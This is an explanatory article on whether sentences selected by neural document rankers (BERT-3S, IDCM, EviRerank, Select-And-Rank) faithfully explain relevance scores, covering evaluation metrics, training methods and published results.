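# Key Sentences as Explanations in Document Ranking: Are They Faithful, and Do They Help People?

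## What it means for selected sentences to explain a relevance score

Document ranking means ordering documents by their relevance to a query, as a search engine does with the pages it finds. Some ranking models use only a few sentences or passages from each document, and their designers present that text as the reason for the document's rank. Research papers call these selected sentences a "rationale" or an "extractive explanation". A selected sentence can be a good reason in several largely unrelated senses, and telling them apart requires knowing roughly how a search system computes a score.

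### From a query to a ranked list

Most neural search systems work in two stages. A fast first search goes through the whole collection and returns a hundred or a thousand candidates. It usually matches keywords, using a formula such as BM25 that weighs how often the query's words occur in a document and how rare they are across the collection. A *reranker*, a slower and more accurate model, then rescores and reorders the candidates. Systems split the work this way because running a large neural network over a million texts for every query is impractical, according to the survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020).

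The typical reranker built after 2019 is a *cross-encoder* based on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. It reads the query and one candidate text together, so each word of the query can affect how the model represents each word of the text. A small final layer turns the result into one number, the relevance score, which the system uses to sort the candidates.

Researchers grade the resulting order with *nDCG* (normalized discounted cumulative gain). Human assessors first give each document a grade g for the query. The document at rank i then contributes

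(2^g − 1) / log₂(i + 1)

so a document of grade 3 adds 7 points at rank 1 but only 3.5 at rank 3. Dividing the total by the total for the best possible order gives a value between 0 and 1. In nDCG@10, only the first ten ranks count.

Most experiments on selected sentences take their queries and relevance grades from the Deep Learning track (TREC-DL) of TREC, a series of search evaluations. Assessors from NIST, the US standards institute, assign the grades. *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) describes the first round, which had 3.2 million web documents, 43 test queries, and grades from 0 (nothing useful) to 3 (a document devoted to the query). The 2020 round had another 45 queries for documents. The query sets are small, but the benchmark is still in use. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025) reports results on it, including an nDCG@10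 of 0.756 on the 2019 queries for GPT-4 prompted to sort the candidates.

The assessors graded whole documents, so their grades can be used to evaluate a ranking but don't show which sentences made a document relevant. The organizers copied the training labels from passages, so a document counts as relevant if it contains a passage that answers the query. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* warns that this may make relevant material look more concentrated in one spot than it naturally is. If so, a system that keeps only a few sentences faces an easier task on this collection than on one where the evidence is spread throughout each document.

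### Documents that do not fit

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), including the query. Google trained it on sequences up to that length, so it has no learned representation for position 513, and the amount of computation grows with the square of the length. Web documents are often longer. Documents in the TREC-DL collection average about 56 sentences, according to *Evaluating the Explainability of Neural Rankers* (Pandian, Ganguly and MacAvaney, 2024). Around 20 sentences fill the window, according to a rough estimate in *Extractive Explanations for Interpretable Text Ranking* (Leonhardt, Rudra and Anand, 2021).

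One option is to cut the document off at the input limit. The common alternative comes from *Deeper Text Understanding for IR with Contextual Neural Language Modeling* (Dai and Callan, 2019). They slid a 150-word window over the document in steps of 75 words, scored each passage separately with the cross-encoder, and gave the document the score of its best passage, a rule they called MaxP. On a collection of news articles with full-sentence queries, MaxP reached an nDCG@20 of 0.529, against 0.491 for scoring only the first passage. On web pages, MaxP did worse, at 0.262 against 0.272, so scoring passages from the whole document does not always improve the ranking.

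Using the highest passage score as the document's score already provides a kind of explanation. The top passage determines the score, and changing the others would have no effect unless one of them scored higher. However, the rule doesn't show which of the passage's 150 words mattered.

Long documents remain a problem for newer rerankers built on large language models. *SumRank* (2026) reports that rerankers that take a whole list of documents at once often do worse on long ones, and it summarizes each document before ranking. Explaining a score is also harder with these models because, as *The Evolution of Reranking Models in Information Retrieval* (2025) describes them, they output an order without an explicit score for each document.

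### Faithful, plausible, useful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it accurately represents how the model reached its output, and *plausible* to the degree that people find it convincing. Researchers usually test the plausibility of selected sentences by comparing them with the sentences that people mark as the reason. A third property, *usefulness*, is whether people who see the explanation do some stated task better or faster.

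Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and mistakes it for the model's actual reasoning. AI-written answers that cite sources can have a similar problem. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out that a cited document can support a statement even though the model did not rely on it. They found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

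Leonhardt and colleagues built the opposite case by planting the sentence "THIS IS A BUG" in every relevant document of a ranking collection, in both the training and test data. They then trained a ranker that chooses its own sentences. It learned to rank by the planted sentence, whatever the query, and its selector almost always put that sentence first. Nobody would accept the sentence as a reason for a document's relevance, but it was the reason for the ranking, and seeing it would help an engineer looking for faults.

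An explanation can be useful without being faithful, so better performance by users is not evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a thought experiment in which a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

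A selection can also look reasonable without being useful for the task at hand. For the query "how long to hold bow in yoga", the top sentence that Leonhardt and colleagues' system selected from its first-ranked page was "How long do I hold yoga poses?" That may help someone decide whether to open the page, but it doesn't tell them how many breaths to hold the pose.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness can't be judged by asking people whether an explanation looks right, because people who could tell would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing explanations with correct answers fails for a related reason, since a faithful explanation of a mistake should look mistaken. For the same yoga query, the system of Leonhardt and colleagues ranked fifth a page whose selected sentence was about drawing a hunting bow. A person would give that sentence a low grade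 because the ranking was wrong, even if the sentence explained the ranking faithfully.

Even plausibility is hard to judge, because people disagree about which documents are relevant, and this makes one person's choice of sentences an unreliable standard for a machine's. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* gives 60% as a commonly cited overlap between two assessors' relevance judgments, with published figures ranging from about 30% to over 70%. According to the survey, better instructions cannot fix this, because relevance is an opinion about what someone else needs.

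### Reading only the selection, or explaining afterwards

Selected sentences come from either a select-then-rank system or a post-hoc method. In a select-then-rank system, a *selector* picks sentences and the ranker reads only those. A post-hoc method takes a finished ranker that has read as much as it can and identifies which sentences mattered, for example by deleting some and rescoring, as Pandian and colleagues do. Post-hoc methods work on rankers already in use, but their results are approximations, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any approximation will depart from the model's real workings on some inputs.

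A select-then-rank system seems to avoid this problem because we know by construction which text its predicting part used. For this reason, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) call such systems "inherently faithful" in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that give extracts as reasons, and they score them only for agreement with human choices. Jacovi and Goldberg object to this reasoning. They argue that inherent interpretability is a claim that needs the same tests as any other explanation.

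The objection is fair, because the construction guarantees only that no unselected sentence entered the ranker. It does not show how the ranker used the sentences it received, and Leonhardt and colleagues concede that their own ranker might rely on only some of them. DeYoung and colleagues also add the condition, in a footnote, that the selecting and predicting parts are independent of each other, but many systems train the two jointly.

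Selections can also be *hard*, where each sentence is either included or excluded, or *soft*, where each sentence or word gets a weight. With a soft selection, the model may still use all the text, including parts with weights close to zero. We can say that the ranker did not process the unselected sentences only if the selection is hard. Hard selections are also easier to understand. Leonhardt and colleagues cite evidence that people struggle to interpret graded weights over long texts. To compare the two forms, DeYoung and colleagues turn weights into a selection by keeping the top k words, where k is the average length of the passages that people marked in the same dataset. Different choices of k can lead to different conclusions about the same weights.

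### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

ERASER uses two measures to test faithfulness without asking people. Both compare the model's output on the full text with its output on an altered version. Let m(x) be the model's score for the text x, and let r be the selected part.

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Comprehensiveness is the drop in score when the selected sentences are removed. A large drop means that they mattered. A negative value means that the score rose without them, so they were probably not the reason for it. Sufficiency is the difference between the original score and the score the model gives when it sees only the selected sentences. Despite the name, a low value is better, because it means that the selected sentences alone nearly reproduce the original score.

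Take an example with invented numbers. The query asks how long cooked beans keep in the fridge, and a document of five sentences scores 0.80. Sentence 2 gives the answer and sentence 4 repeats it in other words, while sentences 1, 3 and 5 are about cooking in bulk, containers and a recipe. The system selects sentences 2 and 4. Alone, they score 0.76. Without them, the rest scores 0.30. Comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.76 = 0.04, which is about what one would hope for from a faithful selection. Had the system selected the other three sentences, the same scores would have given the reverse:

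| Selected sentences | Score alone | Score of the rest | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

Both measures are needed. A system that selects the entire document gets a perfect sufficiency of 0 but explains nothing. Comprehensiveness can also mislead. If a MaxP ranker uses non-overlapping passages and the explanation is its best passage, sufficiency is exactly 0 and comprehensiveness is the difference in score between that passage and the runner-up. When the two passages answer the query equally well, comprehensiveness is close to 0, even though the best passage determined the document's score. Low comprehensiveness may therefore just mean that the document contains repeated information.

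Both measures rely on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. They describe it as a working assumption of the field but don't endorse it. The assumption fails for the bean document, because what sentence 2 adds depends on whether sentence 4 is present.

The measures do at least capture something that agreement with people misses, so one kind of score cannot replace the other. DeYoung and colleagues compared ways of weighting the words behind a model's classification of film reviews as positive or negative. Attention weights, which the model computes internally, agreed best with the words that people had marked, scoring 0.417 on a scale from 0 to 1. LIME, a post-hoc method that fits a simple model to the outputs for altered inputs, scored 0.280, barely above the 0.259 for random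 weights. Yet the words that LIME ranked highest had more effect on the classification, with an average comprehensiveness of 0.187 over several cutoffs, against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random weights. On a fact-checking dataset, however, LIME led on both agreement and comprehensiveness.

These measures were developed for classifiers and suit rankers less well. A ranker with a 512-token limit can rarely process the full document, so exact comprehensiveness is usually hard to compute, as Leonhardt and colleagues note. A ranker's score may also have no fixed scale, unlike a classifier's probability, so Pandian and colleagues divide the change in score by the original score. In the bean example, the drop of 0.50 is 62.5% of the original score.

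The score may not be the right thing to explain, because a searcher sees the order of the documents rather than their scores. The bean document scores 0.80 in full but 0.76 from its selected sentences alone, so it would fall below a rival that scores 0.78. This sufficiency gap of 0.04 could move it down several places if the scores in the list are close together, but would not move it if they are far apart. Pandian and colleagues therefore rescore all the top documents from their selected text and measure how well the new order correlates with the old. This kind of comparison needs only the two orders, so it also works for language-model rerankers that give no scores.

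## Rankers that select passages to save computation: BERT-3S, IDCM and EviRerank

Researchers first ranked long documents from a few sentences to fit BERT's input limit and avoid the computation needed to run it on every part. The sentences that such a ranker relies on can also serve as an explanation, although the selection wasn't designed for that. How much they explain depends on which model selected them and what else affected the document's score.

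### BERT-3S: a score that splits into shares

*Simple Applications of BERT for Ad Hoc Document Retrieval* (2019) ran BERT on one sentence at a time and combined the sentence scores into a document score. Akkalyoncu Yilmaz, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Modeling of Sentence-Level Evidence for Document Retrieval*, developed this into a ranker called Birch, or BERT-3S in its three-sentence version. Document length was one problem. Another was that assessors had graded whole news articles, so there were no labels for training a model on single sentences. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* recounts that Birch instead trained BERT on other short texts, such as tweets, and then applied it unchanged to sentences from the news.

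The document's final score s_f is

s_f = α·s_d + (1 − α)·(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃)

Here s_d is the document's score from the first search, and s₁, s₂ and s₃ are BERT's scores for its three best sentences, in descending order. The constants α and w₁ to w₃ are the same for every document. The researchers tune them by cross-validation, fitting them on some queries and checking them on others.

Take the document about storing beans again, with new invented numbers. Let α be 0.5 and the weights 1, 0.5 and 0.2. The first search gives the document 0.60, and BERT gives its five sentences 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The final score is 0.98:

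| Part of the score | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First search | 0.5 × 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Best sentence | 0.5 × 1 × 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Second sentence | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Third sentence | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.03 |

These shares are exact, which is rare for a neural ranker. They also explain the order of the results, because the difference between two documents' scores is the sum of the differences between their corresponding shares. An engineer could see whether a document ranked above its neighbour because of its best sentence or its keywords.

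However, a sentence's share is how much it contributed to the score, which differs from how much the score would fall without it. If the best sentence were deleted from the page, the second would take the weight of 1, the third would take 0.5, and the fourth would enter the formula. With the first-search score held fixed, the total would fall by only 0.185, to 0.795, although the deleted sentence had a share of 0.45. Both numbers are correct, but a comprehensiveness test would use the drop and therefore rate the sentence much lower than the formula does.

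The formula also breaks the score down only as far as sentences. BERT's 0.9 comes from a large network, and the formula doesn't show whether it depends on the number of days, the word "fridge" or something else. In this example, almost a third of the score comes from the first search, which counts words across the whole document, so someone who sees only the three sentences does not see everything that went into the score.

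*Efficient Long-Document Reranking via Block-Level Embeddings and Top-k Interaction Refinement* (2025) describes BReps, a newer ranker with a similar design. BReps uses a language model to turn each block of a document into a vector in advance. It then scores the document by a weighted sum over the blocks most similar to the query, so each block's share of the score can again be seen directly. An extended version, BReps-TIR, first adjusts the selected blocks' scores in light of one another. The final score is still a sum of block shares, but each share depends partly on what the other blocks contain.

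### IDCM: a cheap model chooses for an expensive one

BERT-3S saves no work at the scoring stage, since BERT must score every sentence before the ranker can keep the best three. Hofstätter, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Intra-Document Cascading*, put a faster model in front. Their ranker, IDCM, scores a document in four steps:

1. It cuts the first 2,000 tokens of the document into up to 40 passages. Each passage has 50 tokens of its own and 7 more on either side, which overlap with its neighbours.
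2. A small selector scores every passage. It blends each word with the words next to it, compares every query word with every passage word, and counts how many of the comparisons are close, middling or distant.
3. The best few passages, usually four, go to the expensive scorer. This is a cross-encoder built on DistilBERT, a six-layer version of BERT.
4. A weighted sum of the three highest DistilBERT scores becomes the document's score.

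So even among the four selected passages, one has no influence on the final number.

Training runs in the opposite order. The researchers first trained the scorer on single passages, and then on documents with no selection, so that it also learned the weights for the top three. They then trained the selector using the scorer's outputs as labels, a form of knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. They trained in stages because ordinary gradient training doesn't work through a yes-or-no choice to keep or drop each passage, though Leonhardt and colleagues found a way to train selector and ranker together. The loss that worked best rewarded the selector for placing the passages the scorer scored highest near the top, regardless of how it ordered the rest.

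The table gives nDCG@10 on TREC-DL 2019 and on 5,193 queries from MS MARCO, the larger collection from which TREC-DL takes its documents.

| Passages that DistilBERT scores | TREC-DL 2019 | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to 40 | 0.688 | 0.450 |
| 4 from the selector | 0.688 | 0.446 |
| 3 from the selector | 0.671 | 0.438 |
| The first 3 in the document | 0.638 | 0.394 |
| The 3 with most query-word matches | 0.624 | 0.393 |

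Ranking with four well-chosen passages works about as well as ranking with all 40, and the differences are not statistically significant. The bottom two rows show that ranking with three passages picked by a simple rule is clearly worse than ranking with three picked by the trained selector. This is relevant to explanation because it shows that the choice of passages matters.

The selector ranks poorly on its own. It reached 0.595 on TREC-DL 2019, and 0.551 when the researchers trained it on relevance labels instead of the scorer's outputs. It can still work as a filter because it only has to get good passages into the top four, which the scorer then evaluates.

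IDCM's selector processes about 40 passages in the time DistilBERT needs for one, and IDCM cut the median time to rerank 100 documents by a factor of more than four. Reranking times also became more predictable, because IDCM gives the scorer the same small number of passages from nearly every document. When DistilBERT scores every passage, queries with long candidate documents take much longer than others.

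Hofstätter and colleagues also checked whether the selector picks the passages that the scorer would score highest. It recovered 60 to 85% of the scorer's top three, depending on how many passages it could select, and did better on relevant documents than on irrelevant ones. If it had recovered all of them, IDCM's document scores would have been identical to those from scoring every passage. For some documents, the two systems therefore base their scores on different text, even though their rankings are equally good. IDCM's passages can explain IDCM's ranking, but they would be an unreliable explanation of what DistilBERT does with the full document. The lower recall on irrelevant documents is a problem because people most want an explanation when an irrelevant page ranks high.

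Besides the start of documents, both models often favoured the very last passage. The first and last passages have seven tokens of blank padding on one side, where other passages overlap with their neighbours. Hofstätter and colleagues suspect that the scorer learned to use this padding as a sign of position, and that the selector then learned to do the same from the scorer. If they are right, a passage can be selected partly because of how the software splits the page, not only because of its content, and a person looking at the passage would have no way to notice.

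### EviRerank: selecting text for a language model

Li, Gaussier and colleagues (2024), in *EviRerank*, found that selecting passages still improves ranking with language models, even though these models accept far longer inputs than BERT. In earlier versions of the paper, they call the system KeyB2, or KeyB2+ when it includes a summary.

EviRerank cuts a document into blocks of at most 63 tokens, preferably at the ends of sentences, and scores each block with one of three selectors: BM25, a bi-encoder (which turns the query and the block into separate vectors and compares them), or a small cross-encoder. All three are ready-made, and none learned from the language model that does the final scoring.

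The system then works within a budget of 600 tokens, of which up to 480 go to the selected blocks. It adds blocks from the highest score downwards and stops when the next one does not fit. It also stops if it already has a minimum number of blocks and the next block's score is below a set fraction of the best block's score. With the cross-encoder on TREC-DL 2019, the minimum was five blocks and the fraction was 0.2. A document with only a few high-scoring blocks therefore contributes less text than one with many. The system puts the selected blocks back into their original order.

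EviRerank then adds a summary of up to 120 tokens, made up of a few more blocks copied from the document. It chooses these by averaging the vectors of all the blocks and picking those closest to the average, without using the query. A LLaMA 2 model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned for ranking, then processes the query with the selected blocks and the summary, and outputs one score.

Li and colleagues compared this with the same language model trained on the same examples but given the document in other ways. These are their nDCG@10 results:

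| What the language model receives | TREC-DL 2019 | TREC-DL 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4,096 tokens of the document | 0.701 | 0.386 |
| The first 600 tokens | 0.692 | – |
| Each block separately, keeping the best score | 0.643 | 0.341 |
| EviRerank with BM25 | 0.744 | 0.457 |
| EviRerank with the bi-encoder | 0.743 | 0.465 |
| EviRerank with the cross-encoder | 0.743 | 0.475 |

The first 600 tokens did slightly worse than the long version, so shortening the document does not explain the gain. Part of the larger gain on the 2023 queries may come from the selector's ability to pick up text beyond the 4,096-token cutoff. Documents in that collection average 3,782 tokens, so many must exceed the cutoff. The 2019 documents average 1,958 tokens and mostly fit within it, but selection helped there too.

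In an earlier version of the paper, selection also cut the time to rerank 100 documents from 51 seconds to between 6 and 12 seconds. Li and colleagues report that the gains also hold for RankZephyr, a language model that sorts a list of documents instead of scoring them one by one.

The three selectors score within 0.001 of each other on the 2019 queries. BM25 selects blocks by exact word matches and the other two by meaning, so they are unlikely to pick the same blocks every time. When their selections differ, they offer different "reasons" for rankings of nearly the same quality. We therefore cannot tell from ranking quality which selection is the right explanation, or whether there is a single right one. Separate fine-tuning probably also helped keep the scores close, since Li and colleagues trained the language model on the text from each selector and it could adapt to that text, whereas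 IDCM's scorer could not.

### Attention weights as evidence

Li and colleagues offer a reason why less text can work better. Language models contain many *attention heads*. For each token, a head assigns weights that sum to 1 across the tokens the model can draw on, and a higher weight means more information flows from that token. The researchers looked at these weights in RankLLaMA, an existing reranker built on LLaMA 2.

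They took the query "where is Paris" and the document "Paris is a city in France", then inserted a sentence about apples. In one early head, the attention weight from "France" to the query word "Paris" fell from 0.210 to 0.115. In a late head, it fell from 0.130 to 0.086. In a head between these two, it stayed close to 0.650.

They then cut 500 relevant documents from MS MARCO into chunks of 64 tokens. For each chunk, they measured the attention from its tokens to the query and correlated this with the chunk's relevance. The average correlation was 0.60 in the middle head, and 0.35 and 0.28 in the other two. Adding 800 to 1,800 tokens from an irrelevant document lowered the correlations in all three heads and could make them negative in the early head. Text added after the relevant document did more harm than text added before it. Li and colleagues conclude that irrelevant text weakens the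 model's focus on what is relevant.

The measurements are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Since the weights sum to 1, extra text before a passage takes a share of the total almost automatically. RankLLaMA works from left to right, so extra text after a passage cannot change any weight inside the text before it. In that case, the drop in correlation must come from including the irrelevant chunks in the calculation, not from any loss of focus in the relevant ones. The relevance labels came from a small cross-encoder, the same one that serves as a selector in EviRerank, so the correlation measures agreement between two models. Finally, RankLLaMA computes its score from the last token of the input, and the weights from document to query do not show how much that token drew on the relevant passage.

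These details relate to an older dispute about whether attention weights explain anything. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied text classifiers built on recurrent networks, an older design than BERT. The words with the most attention were often not the words whose removal changed the output most. For many inputs, they could also construct a very different set of weights that left the output almost the same. They argued that if two incompatible sets of weights lead to the same answer, neither can be trusted as the reason for it.

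Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights one input at a time while holding the rest of the network fixed, so no trained model had produced those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to reach similar predictions with different attention. The resulting weights were less helpful than the ordinary ones for guiding a simpler model, which suggests that the ordinary weights had captured something real. They also argued that an output can have more than one valid explanation, and that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what the explanation is for.

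The reply makes a good case that attention weights carry information, but it does not establish that a passage with high attention caused a high score, which faithfulness requires. The film-review results of DeYoung and colleagues, in which LIME beat attention on comprehensiveness, also suggest that attention may not be faithful. Faithfulness is even harder to establish for RankLLaMA, because it has about a thousand attention heads and Li and colleagues report detailed figures for three. Their ranking results give stronger evidence that selecting passages helps than the attention weights give about why it helps.

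### What a selection made for speed explains

IDCM and EviRerank make hard selections, so the reasons for a score must lie in the selected text. An engineer who wants to know why a bad page came first can therefore search a few hundred tokens instead of a long document. BERT-3S doesn't narrow the search this way, because it also uses a first-search score that covers the whole document.

The limit is less helpful when a good page ranks low. If the four selected passages are weak, the page may have nothing better, or the selector may have missed the part that answers the query. The selected passages don't show which is true, so someone would have to run the slower scorer on every passage, which is the computation the selector was meant to avoid.

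When a separate model selects the passages, explaining the selection means explaining that model. This does not apply to BERT-3S, where the same BERT scores determine both which sentences count and how much. IDCM's selector imitates its scorer, so it selects roughly the passages that it predicts the scorer would rate highly. Its formula also adds up a contribution from each query word, so one could work out which words led to a passage being selected, though not why the network treats two words as similar. EviRerank's selectors do not imitate its language model in this way.

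An earlier version of Li and colleagues' paper describes all three selectors as explainable. That is fair for BM25, where one can list the matching words and their weights, but hard to accept for the cross-encoder, which is the same general kind of neural network as the rankers that people want explained.

EviRerank gives the language model a summary along with the blocks chosen for the query. The summary is also made of blocks copied word for word from the document, so the model still receives at most 600 tokens of the original text, all of which can be identified. This would not be true of a system like SumRank if its summaries are newly written, because the ranker would then process sentences that are not in the document. But an explanation of EviRerank's ranking that shows only the blocks chosen for the query would leave out up to a fifth of the 600-token budget. Showing the summary as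 well would be more faithful but probably less plausible, since people would see text with no evident connection to their query.

That extra text seems to affect the ranking, although it is unclear how. In the earlier version of the paper, the system scored 0.738 on TREC-DL 2019 with the summary, 0.731 with three random blocks instead, and 0.727 with more query-related text and no summary. These differences are small for 43 queries. If they are real, a random sample of the page helps the language model more than additional query-related text does, perhaps because it indicates what the page as a whole is about. No single sentence in the sample would then explain the score.

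The summary also lets unselected text affect the page's score indirectly. EviRerank picks the summary blocks by their closeness to the average of all the blocks, so every block influences the selection. Adding a long appendix on canning to the bean page, for example, would shift the average towards canning and might change which blocks enter the summary. The page's score could then change even if the language model received none of the appendix.

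## Select-And-Rank: a ranker trained to choose its own sentences

IDCM's selector learns to imitate a finished scorer, and EviRerank uses ready-made selectors. Select-And-Rank, by Leonhardt and colleagues, trains the selector and the ranker together, so the selector learns from the ranking mistakes its choices lead to. The researchers designed it from the start to be explainable, with scores that people could trace to a set of sentences, and aimed only for it to rank about as well as other models of its time.

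### From sentences to a score

The selector gives each sentence in a document a weight wᵢ for the query. A softmax function turns these weights into probabilities that sum to 1:

pᵢ = exp(wᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ)

The k sentences with the highest weights go to the ranker in their original order. The ranker is an ordinary BERT cross-encoder that outputs scores between 0 and 1, and it never receives the rest of the document.

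Leonhardt and colleagues tried two selectors. The linear selector averages the word vectors in a sentence and those in the query, passes both averages through a single linear layer, and scores the sentence by the dot product of the results. It ignores word order and neighbouring sentences. Because averaging and the linear layer both preserve sums, the sentence's score is the average of the scores for every pair of one query word and one sentence word, so an engineer could list the word pairs that got a sentence selected.

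The other selector is an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the document word by word in both directions. An attention step emphasises the words that matter for the query, and the selector then condenses each sentence into one vector by keeping the highest value in each dimension. The sentence's weight is the cosine similarity between this vector and the query's vector. Because the LSTM processes the whole document, neighbouring sentences can affect a sentence's weight.

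Both selectors are small compared with BERT and can handle up to 5,000 tokens of a document. The researchers set k to 20 because about half of the sentences in their collections have fewer than 25 tokens, so 20 sentences roughly fill BERT's input.

### Learning to select without sentence labels

The training data doesn't show which sentences are the right ones. Each training example contains a query, a more relevant document d⁺ and a less relevant document d⁻, and the loss is

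L = max(0, 0.2 − R(q, d⁺) + R(q, d⁻))

where R is the ranker's score. If the two documents score 0.55 and 0.50, the loss is 0.15. It reaches zero once the better document leads by 0.2. The selector has to learn which sentences to pass on from this signal alone.

Ordinary gradient training can't directly teach a ranker to select its top k sentences. It measures how the loss responds to a tiny change in each weight, but a tiny change in a sentence's weight usually leaves the top k the same. The loss then stays constant until the weight changes enough to alter the selection, which abruptly changes the ranker's input. Earlier systems often got around this with REINFORCE, an algorithm that tries random selections and makes the successful ones more likely. Soft selection is another option, but the ranker still has to process the whole document. Leonhardt and colleagues instead combined three existing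 techniques.

**Gumbel noise.** For each sentence, the training program draws a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 and computes

gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ)

rᵢ = log pᵢ + gᵢ

With this noise, sentence i gets the highest key rᵢ with probability exactly pᵢ. Taking the k highest keys is therefore equivalent to drawing k different sentences at random according to the selector's probabilities. During training, the ranker also processes sentences that the selector doesn't currently favour, so the selector can learn that they help.

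**Relaxed top-k sampling.** The program also computes a soft version of the same choice, in k rounds. It starts with αᵢ = rᵢ and gives each sentence a share of the round:

aᵢ = exp(αᵢ / t) / Σₘ exp(αₘ / t)

Before the next round, it adds log(1 − aᵢ) to each αᵢ, which lowers αᵢ most for sentences that have already received a large share. The sum of a sentence's shares over all the rounds is its soft selection value vᵢ. The researchers set the temperature t to 1. A lower temperature would push the values towards 0 and 1.

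Take the page about storing beans again, where sentences 2 and 4 answer the query. Let k be 2, and suppose that the selector already prefers those two sentences. With invented probabilities and one draw of noise, the calculation goes like this:

| Sentence | Probability p | Noise g | Key r | Share in round 1 | Share in round 2 | Soft value v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (cooking in bulk) | 0.10 | 0.37 | −1.94 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
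| 2 (the answer) | 0.40 | −0.19 | −1.10 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| 3 (containers) | 0.15 | 1.50 | −0.40 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| 4 (the answer again) | 0.30 | 0.67 | −0.53 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| 5 (a recipe) | 0.05 | −0.48 | −3.47 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The soft values sum to 2, the number of sentences to select, apart from rounding. Sentence 3 drew a large noise value and replaced sentence 2, so the ranker processes sentences 3 and 4 in this training step. Over many draws, the selection would be sentences 2 and 4 about 37% of the time and sentences 3 and 4 about 12%.

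**The straight-through step.** To connect the selector to the loss, the program could multiply every word vector in sentence 3 by 0.72 and every word vector in sentence 4 by 0.65. The loss would then depend smoothly on the soft values, but the ranker would receive distorted words. The straight-through estimator avoids this by computing the score from the original vectors and then calculating the gradient as if the multiplication had taken place. For a selected sentence with word vectors tⱼ, the signal that reaches the selector is

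∂L/∂vᵢ = Σⱼ (∂L/∂tⱼ) · tⱼ

This estimates how the loss would change if the sentence's word vectors were slightly larger. If enlarging sentence 3's vectors would raise the loss, the update lowers that sentence's weight. Sentence 2 gets no signal of its own because the ranker never processed it, but its share still rises when sentence 3's falls, since the shares in each round sum to 1.

The estimate is rough because scaling up a sentence's vectors is not the same as adding or deleting the sentence. A high weight reflects the selector's learned prediction that a sentence will help the ranker. It doesn't measure how much the sentence contributed to a particular score.

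After training, the selector drops the noise and takes the k sentences with the highest weights, so the same query and document always give the same selection.

### Ranking quality

Leonhardt and colleagues reranked candidates from three collections: TREC-DL 2019, Core17 (50 queries over 1.8 million news articles) and ClueWeb09 (200 queries over web pages). These are the nDCG@20 results with 20 selected sentences:

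| What BERT receives | TREC-DL | Core17 | ClueWeb09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first search only) | 0.487 | 0.395 | 0.277 |
| 20 random sentences | 0.492 | 0.345 | 0.236 |
| 20 sentences chosen by another BERT | 0.501 | 0.399 | 0.294 |
| 20 sentences chosen by BM25 | 0.568 | 0.412 | 0.297 |
| 20 sentences chosen by word-vector similarity | 0.571 | 0.414 | 0.286 |
| 20 sentences from the jointly trained linear selector | 0.597 | 0.411 | 0.303 |
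| 20 sentences from the jointly trained LSTM selector | 0.590 | 0.403 | 0.292 |
| The start of the document, up to 512 tokens | 0.581 | 0.419 | 0.313 |

On TREC-DL, the linear selector did significantly better than the first search, random sentences and the sentences that another BERT chose. It also beat BERT-3S, which scored 0.519. Its leads over BM25 selection, word-vector selection and truncated BERT were not significant. On Core17 and ClueWeb09, its only significant lead was over random sentences, and truncated BERT scored slightly higher on both.

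Selecting sentences did not clearly help or hurt compared with truncating the document, which is roughly what the researchers had hoped for. But a test on 43 queries can easily miss a real difference, and they ran all their experiments with one fixed random seed. The Core17 and ClueWeb09 results are also weak evidence about whether selection loses anything, because the linear selector's lead over the first search was not significant there either.

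It is also hard to tell how much joint training helped. The jointly trained ranker was trained on selected sentences, while the ranker in the rows with BM25, word vectors and another BERT was trained on truncated documents and was given selected sentences only at test time. Some of the rise from 0.571 to 0.597 may come from this difference, and a ranker fine-tuned on the BM25 selections would have been a fairer comparison.

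The more elaborate selector did no better than the linear one. This is good for explanation because the linear selector, which scores each sentence separately, is easier to inspect.

### Removing the top sentences, and planting one

The ranker receives the selected sentences as plain text, without their weights. It may not rely most on the sentence that the selector puts first, so this has to be tested by experiment.

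Leonhardt and colleagues took the 20 selected sentences of each TREC-DL document, removed the N with the highest weights, and ranked the documents again. Ranking quality fell more than when they removed N random sentences from the same 20. On average, then, the selector's order of importance is related to what the ranker uses.

However, the test measures the loss of ranking quality, while an explanation should account for a ranking whether it is good or bad. If an irrelevant page ranks high because of one misleading sentence, removing that sentence would push the page down and improve nDCG. A selector that correctly put that sentence first would therefore score worse on this test. The result is also an average, so the top sentence could still be unimportant in any single document.

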